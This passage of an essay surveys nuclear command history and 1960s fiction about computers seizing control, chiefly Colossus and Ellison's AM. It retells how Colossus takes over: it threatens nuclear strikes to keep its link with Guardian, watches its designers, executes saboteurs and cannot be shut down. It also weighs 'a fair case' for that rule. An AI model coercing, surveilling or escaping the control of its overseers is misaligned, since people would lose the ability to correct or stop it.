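When *Dr. Strangelove* opened in January 1964, no lock prevented an American bomber or missile crew from using its weapons without permission. The journalist Eric Schlosser recounts the history in *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (Common Dreams, 2014). The Kennedy administration decided to fit coded switches, called permissive action links, to the nuclear weapons it kept with its NATO allies in Europe. The first switches had a four-digit code, split between two people. The Air Force and Navy resisted switches on the weapons in their sole custody. They feared that crews might not receive the code in a war, or that saboteurs might use the locks to disable the missiles. They preferred to rely on discipline, psychological screening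 and a rule that two people must act together. American bombers and missiles got their switches only in the early 1970s.

Permissive action links work the opposite way from the CRM 114, since the crew need a code to arm the bomb rather than to call off the attack. If the White House had held such a code, Kong could not have detonated his bomb without it, even though he believed the war was real.

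Presidents had also delegated some of their authority in advance. In late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let the heads of SAC and of the Atlantic and European commands use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president. The instructions were secret, and Time told its readers that SAC could send its attack order only on presidential authority. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in January 1961 an adviser warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war, but Kennedy left the instructions in force. In 1963 defence secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, but he still recommended renewing the instructions. Johnson did so in March 1964,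 while *Fail-Safe* was awaiting release.

Plan R therefore resembled a real secret, but the real authority went to more senior commanders. Burr (2001) shows in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and that he repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The head of a single base, like Ripper, would not have been among them. The real instructions were looser than Plan R in one respect, because they apparently allowed the commander in Europe to answer an overwhelming conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

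Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, thought the evidence settled the argument with the officials. In a review of Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that the risks were "far greater than officially admitted". The records support *Dr. Strangelove* better than *Fail-Safe*, because they concern what people with weapons were able and allowed to do and don't make the condenser in *Fail-Safe* any more plausible.

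In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union completed a partial counterpart to the doomsday machine in Dr. Strangelove. Perimeter was a network of sensors and computers for launching Soviet missiles if nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil and nobody could reach the leadership. KPBS (2009) called it "a doomsday machine of sorts". Unlike the film's machine, Perimeter did nothing until someone activated it, and it would have fired missiles at the United States rather than poisoning the whole earth. As in the film, though, the Soviet government kept the system secret from the Americans.

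## Computers that take command: Colossus and "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream"

In *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, presidents try to stop an attack and machines hinder them. The president in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) gives a computer sole control of his country's nuclear weapons and then announces the decision to the world. Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) takes place long after three governments have handed a war over to computers, when only five people are left alive.

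Dennis Feltham Jones (1917–1981) was a British naval commander in the Second World War and lived in Cornwall, according to Hachette's *The Fall of Colossus*. *Colossus* was his first novel. Kirkus Reviews (1967), which dismissed Caidin's book a year later, wrote that Jones handled his material "with precision and assurance".

### How Colossus takes over

The story takes place in the 1990s in the United States of North America. The country's new defence computer, Colossus, lies inside the Rocky Mountains, deliberately sealed so that nobody can reach it or turn it off. Colossus cannot act in anger and no enemy can break into it, so the president expects the world to be safer once humans no longer make the military decisions. He is also delighted to give up that responsibility. Professor Charles Forbin, who led the project, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the president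 dismisses them.

Colossus then reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, and the Soviets admit that they do and that it is called Guardian. Colossus asks for a direct line to it. This alarms Forbin because, according to the publisher's summary of Hachette's *Colossus*, the computer he built "shouldn't be able to ask at all". He agrees anyway, since learning more about the enemy's computer seems to be part of defending the country. Guardian makes the same request to its builders, and both governments consent.

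The two computers start with mathematics and soon exchange scientific theories that no human has thought of, too quickly for people on either side to follow. Each government worries that its computer is giving away military secrets, and the two leaders agree to cut the line. The computers demand that it be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. Each computer could shoot down the missile heading for its own country, but both refuse until they can talk to each other again. The leaders give in. The computers destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

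Neither government can retaliate, because the computers control all the weapons it would need. The AI researcher David Pynadath (2007) jokes in *Evil AI @ The Movies* that a machine with so many missiles could have conquered the world with one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." He also calls the discovery of Guardian the computer's key strategic move. This explains the takeover better, because the Soviet Union could have answered Colossus's threats with its own missiles if Guardian had not become an ally.

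Colossus now watches Forbin constantly through cameras and microphones. Forbin and Academician Kupri, Guardian's designer, plan to disable the warheads a few at a time during routine maintenance. The computers decide they no longer need Kupri and the other Guardian scientists and order their deaths. To get messages to his colleagues, Forbin pretends to be having an affair with one of them, Cleo Markham.

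The sabotage seems to be going well when Colossus announces that it controls the world. It tells Forbin to start work on a more powerful successor, which will take over the Isle of Wight and force the residents to leave. Then a warhead explodes in an American silo. Colossus has noticed the tampering and set off the warhead, and it fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as further punishment. Forbin begs it to kill him, but Colossus tells him that he will come to respect and even love it.

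### What the order explains

Colossus gives its own account of these events in a worldwide broadcast near the end of the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes the central claim: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." Other writers word the line slightly differently, but the meaning is the same.

Theory and Practice's review *Colossus (1970)* (2022) accepts the computer's stated aim, describing its code as requiring it to prevent war and nothing else. Its one-word verdict on the film is "Logical". The online magazine Strange Horizons explains that people start wars, so a machine that has to guarantee peace must control people. This is the literal obedience Wiener had warned about, and it explains most of the takeover. The link to Guardian lets Colossus rule out a Soviet attack, and the surveillance and executions protect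 Colossus itself, the only thing keeping the peace.

The nuclear missile launches are harder to explain, since Colossus was built to prevent nuclear war. In the broadcast, Colossus says it killed thousands to establish control and save millions later. The order may also be too loose to forbid the launches. It doesn't require Colossus to leave people alive or free, and if war means fighting between countries, two allied computers firing missiles to frighten their own builders are not at war.

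Colossus can see that what people say may differ from what they need. Pynadath quotes a scene in which it asks Forbin how many times a week he requires a woman. Forbin says every night, and Colossus objects that it asked what he required, not what he wanted. A machine this alert to loose language could probably work out that the president did not mean "prevent war" to include enslaving him, but understanding his intention gives it no reason to follow it.

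SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computer differently, as one that "develops ambitions of its own, ignoring all commands". Ignoring commands is weak evidence of such ambitions, because the designers wanted a computer that nobody, including them, could interfere with. The computer's request for a link isn't strong evidence either. It surprises Forbin, but Wiener's checkers program also surprised its programmer when it was only playing to win.

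Colossus's goals after it ends war are better evidence that it has a will of its own. It promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and it wants bigger computers built to pursue knowledge. Some of this might still serve its original order to prevent war, because hungry countries may fight and people who love Colossus are less likely to tamper with its warheads. But Colossus does not need to explore the universe to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other.

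The broadcast is not entirely trustworthy, since Colossus is trying to persuade billions of people to submit and so has reason to promise them food and present its rule as the peace they asked for. In the same speech it predicts that they will defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". Its actions are a safer guide to its motives, and almost everything it does to gain power would also help it prevent war. The order therefore explains why it takes over, but some of its plans for the world seem to be its own.

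Jones made the computer's rule harsher in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), in which it has banned art and a sect worships it as a god. He softened it in the third book, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), in which a group of humans gets Colossus working again to defend the earth against Martians who want its oxygen. According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, Colossus decides to let the Martians have the oxygen, because the expanding sun will one day engulf the earth and people will need Mars as a refuge. By the end, Colossus is humanity's guardian until people learn to look after themselves. These later books are weak evidence of what Jones had in mind in 1966, but Colossus's role in the last one goes well beyond preventing war.

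### The film

Joseph Sargent directed the film from a script by James Bridges. TCM's *The Forbin Project* gives the New York opening as 4 May 1970. Universal first released the film under that title to avoid confusion with bodybuilder Steve Reeves's *Hercules* films, and restored *Colossus* to the title later that year.

The film follows the novel fairly closely until the missile launches, which turn out worse in the film. Colossus gets its link back in time to stop the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. Both governments lie about what happened. The Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite. As a result, people who might have objected to the computers do not know about the threat.

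Bridges also adds a second attempt to stop Colossus, in which Forbin's programmers try to overload it with a doctored test program. Colossus has the men responsible shot outside their workplace and orders that their bodies lie there for a day. Forbin's pretended affair with Markham becomes real. The new computer complex will occupy Crete, home to half a million people, instead of the Isle of Wight. Colossus punishes the sabotage by exploding two warheads in their silos, one in each country, and Los Angeles survives.

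In the novel, Colossus communicates by teletype, and Kirkus Reviews quotes a phrase about its "busy self-important chatter". In the film, it builds itself a speech synthesiser and uses it to offer the world "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death".

The film ends with Colossus predicting that Forbin will love it and Forbin answering "Never!" In the novel he gives the same answer, but Jones adds one more word, "Never?" The novel's ending is more disturbing because Forbin has begun to wonder whether Colossus is right about him. His refusal in the film does not free him, but it assures the audience that his mind is his own. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* liked the film but complained that the script lacked an effective ending.

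SF Encyclopedia describes the film's subtext as the usual one, that it is better to be "human and idiotic", even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender to machines. This fits the film's last word better than the novel's. But the film also makes a fair case for Colossus. The computer has stopped the two countries from going to war, and its claim that people have suffered worse human rulers is not absurd in the century of Hitler and Stalin. The weak point in this case is that nobody can remove Colossus if it turns out to be wrong.

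An essay on the film, also called *Colossus*, connects it to anxieties about computer networks. The film reached cinemas a few months after researchers linked computers at UCLA and Stanford in the first connection on ARPANET, the military-funded network that led to the internet. The timing may have helped audiences believe in the link with Guardian, but the ARPANET connection cannot have inspired the idea, because Jones had published the novel three years earlier. The SAGE centres had been exchanging data since the 1950s.

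The film cost $2 million and failed at the box office. Universal opened it without publicity at a single New York cinema, where it took $7,473 in its first week. After the title change, Universal released it again on 37 screens in the New York area, where it took about $150,000. The cinemas tracked by the trade paper *Variety* took $308,828 in total. The Control Data Corporation had lent the production $4.8 million worth of real computers, more than twice the film's budget, in return for having its name in view.

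The critics were kinder. Vincent Canby wrote in *The New York Times* that the film was no *Dr. Strangelove* but had surprising moments of humour and intelligence. In 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*.

### Colossus and HAL

In 1970, most people would have associated murderous computers with HAL 9000, which runs the spaceship in Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and kills most of the crew. SF Encyclopedia contrasts the "neurotic HAL" with Colossus, an old-school artificial intelligence that is "emotionless, arrogant and practically omnipotent".

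HAL and Colossus also become dangerous for different reasons. Franklin explains that HAL goes mad because his logical nature conflicts with a lie in his programming. Better engineering might have saved his crew. Colossus, by contrast, has one overriding instruction and never breaks down, so better engineering would only have made it harder to resist. When the president's staff ask Forbin how it detected Guardian, he says that it may be built better than they thought.

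An astronaut stops HAL by disconnecting his higher functions. Nobody can do that to Colossus, and Pynadath puts the difference down to who paid for them. HAL came from a space exploration programme, whose designers left the crew a way to shut him off. Colossus came from the military, whose designers feared Soviet saboteurs and so made it impossible for anyone to get in. Pynadath means this as a joke about research funding, but it is a good account of the designers' mistake, which was to worry so much about other people that they overlooked the danger from the machine itself.

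Pynadath also writes, without giving a source, that Universal made *Colossus* before *2001* came out and held it back as too grim until Kubrick's film succeeded.

### AM

Harlan Ellison (1934–2018) published "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" in the March 1967 issue of *If*, which later published del Rey's review of *The God Machine*. Ellison said he wrote the story in a single night and took the title from a friend's drawing of a rag doll with no mouth. The story won a Hugo, the science fiction award that fans vote for.

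Ellison's characters explain that the Cold War turned into a third world war, which became too complicated for people to manage. The Americans, Russians and Chinese each dug into the earth and built a computer to run the war, and they kept adding parts until the machines had honeycombed the planet. Then one of the computers became conscious and linked itself to the other two. It ran the war against everybody until only four men and one woman were left.

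The meaning of the computer's name, AM, changes as this happens. It first stands for Allied Mastercomputer and then for Adaptive Manipulator, both of which describe a useful machine. After it becomes conscious, frightened people call it the Aggressive Menace. Finally it calls itself AM, from René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

AM hates people because they made it. In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, it describes "how much I've come to hate you since I began to live". It says that it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, about four times the distance from the earth to the sun, and that covering every tiny part of them with the word "hate" would not express a billionth of what it feels. Ted, the narrator, compares AM's hatred to a prisoner's rage. He explains that people gave AM a mind that could create but nothing to create with, and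 that it can only exist, unable to go anywhere or belong anywhere.

Ted's explanation makes sense, but he is not a reliable witness. AM has altered the other survivors' minds, and Ted insists that it has left his alone, yet he is convinced that they all hate him. Nothing in the story supports his claim that machines have always loathed the people who built them. According to the Scientific American article, many neuroscientists do not think the qualities needed for consciousness are unique to living tissue. If they are right, AM's awakening is less far-fetched than it looks, though a conscious computer would not have to be vengeful.

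When the story opens, the five have been inside AM for 109 years. AM has made them practically immortal and unable to kill themselves. It has turned Benny, once a brilliant scientist, into something like an ape, and it blinds him when he tries to climb out. LitCharts' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream Summary* describes the first scene, in which the group look up at the hanging corpse of Gorrister, one of the five, which proves to be another of AM's tricks when Gorrister himself walks up.

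AM also starves them. One of the men, Nimdok, has a vision of canned food in distant ice caverns, and they make a terrible journey to reach it. The cans are there, but AM has provided nothing to open them with. Benny, mad with hunger, attacks Gorrister and starts to eat his face.

At that moment Ted realises that the others can die if somebody else kills them. He kills Benny and Gorrister with a spear of ice. Ellen, the only woman, understands what he is doing and kills Nimdok, and Ted then kills her. AM can keep people alive indefinitely but cannot bring them back from the dead, so it has lost four of its five victims.

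Ted has no time to kill himself. AM turns him into a slow, jelly-like creature that cannot harm itself, and distorts his sense of time to prolong the punishment. Some centuries later, he takes comfort that the others are safe. The story's last line is its title. AM has won in that it can make Ted suffer for as long as it likes, but for the first time in over a century a human being has done something that AM did not want and cannot undo.

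No order could explain why AM torments the five survivors for a century, but orders might explain the genocide. Each of the three computers had instructions to kill the enemy, and once they joined together, their combined enemies included almost everyone. A machine following those instructions literally might have killed nearly all of humanity. Ellison does not suggest this, however, and it would not explain why AM left five people alive. AM has an independent will that Caidin's computer, on the better-supported reading, lacks.

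The story hardly explains why AM chose these particular people. Ellison returned to the question almost thirty years later, when he scripted and helped design a computer game of the same name. According to SF Encyclopedia's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, why AM chose the five is the game's central question, although the characters differ slightly from those in the story and many other details are different.

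Franklin calls *Colossus* "a good example" of the 1960s fiction about computers gaining mastery and Ellison's story "the masterpiece of this genre". He does not give his reasons, and the two works have different strengths. Ellison's is more powerful, and no other story in this group makes defeat by a machine so painful to imagine. But it covers the decision to build AM in a few sentences, whereas Jones shows a president giving up control of his weapons, and Forbin agreeing to the link, for reasons that seem sensible to them.
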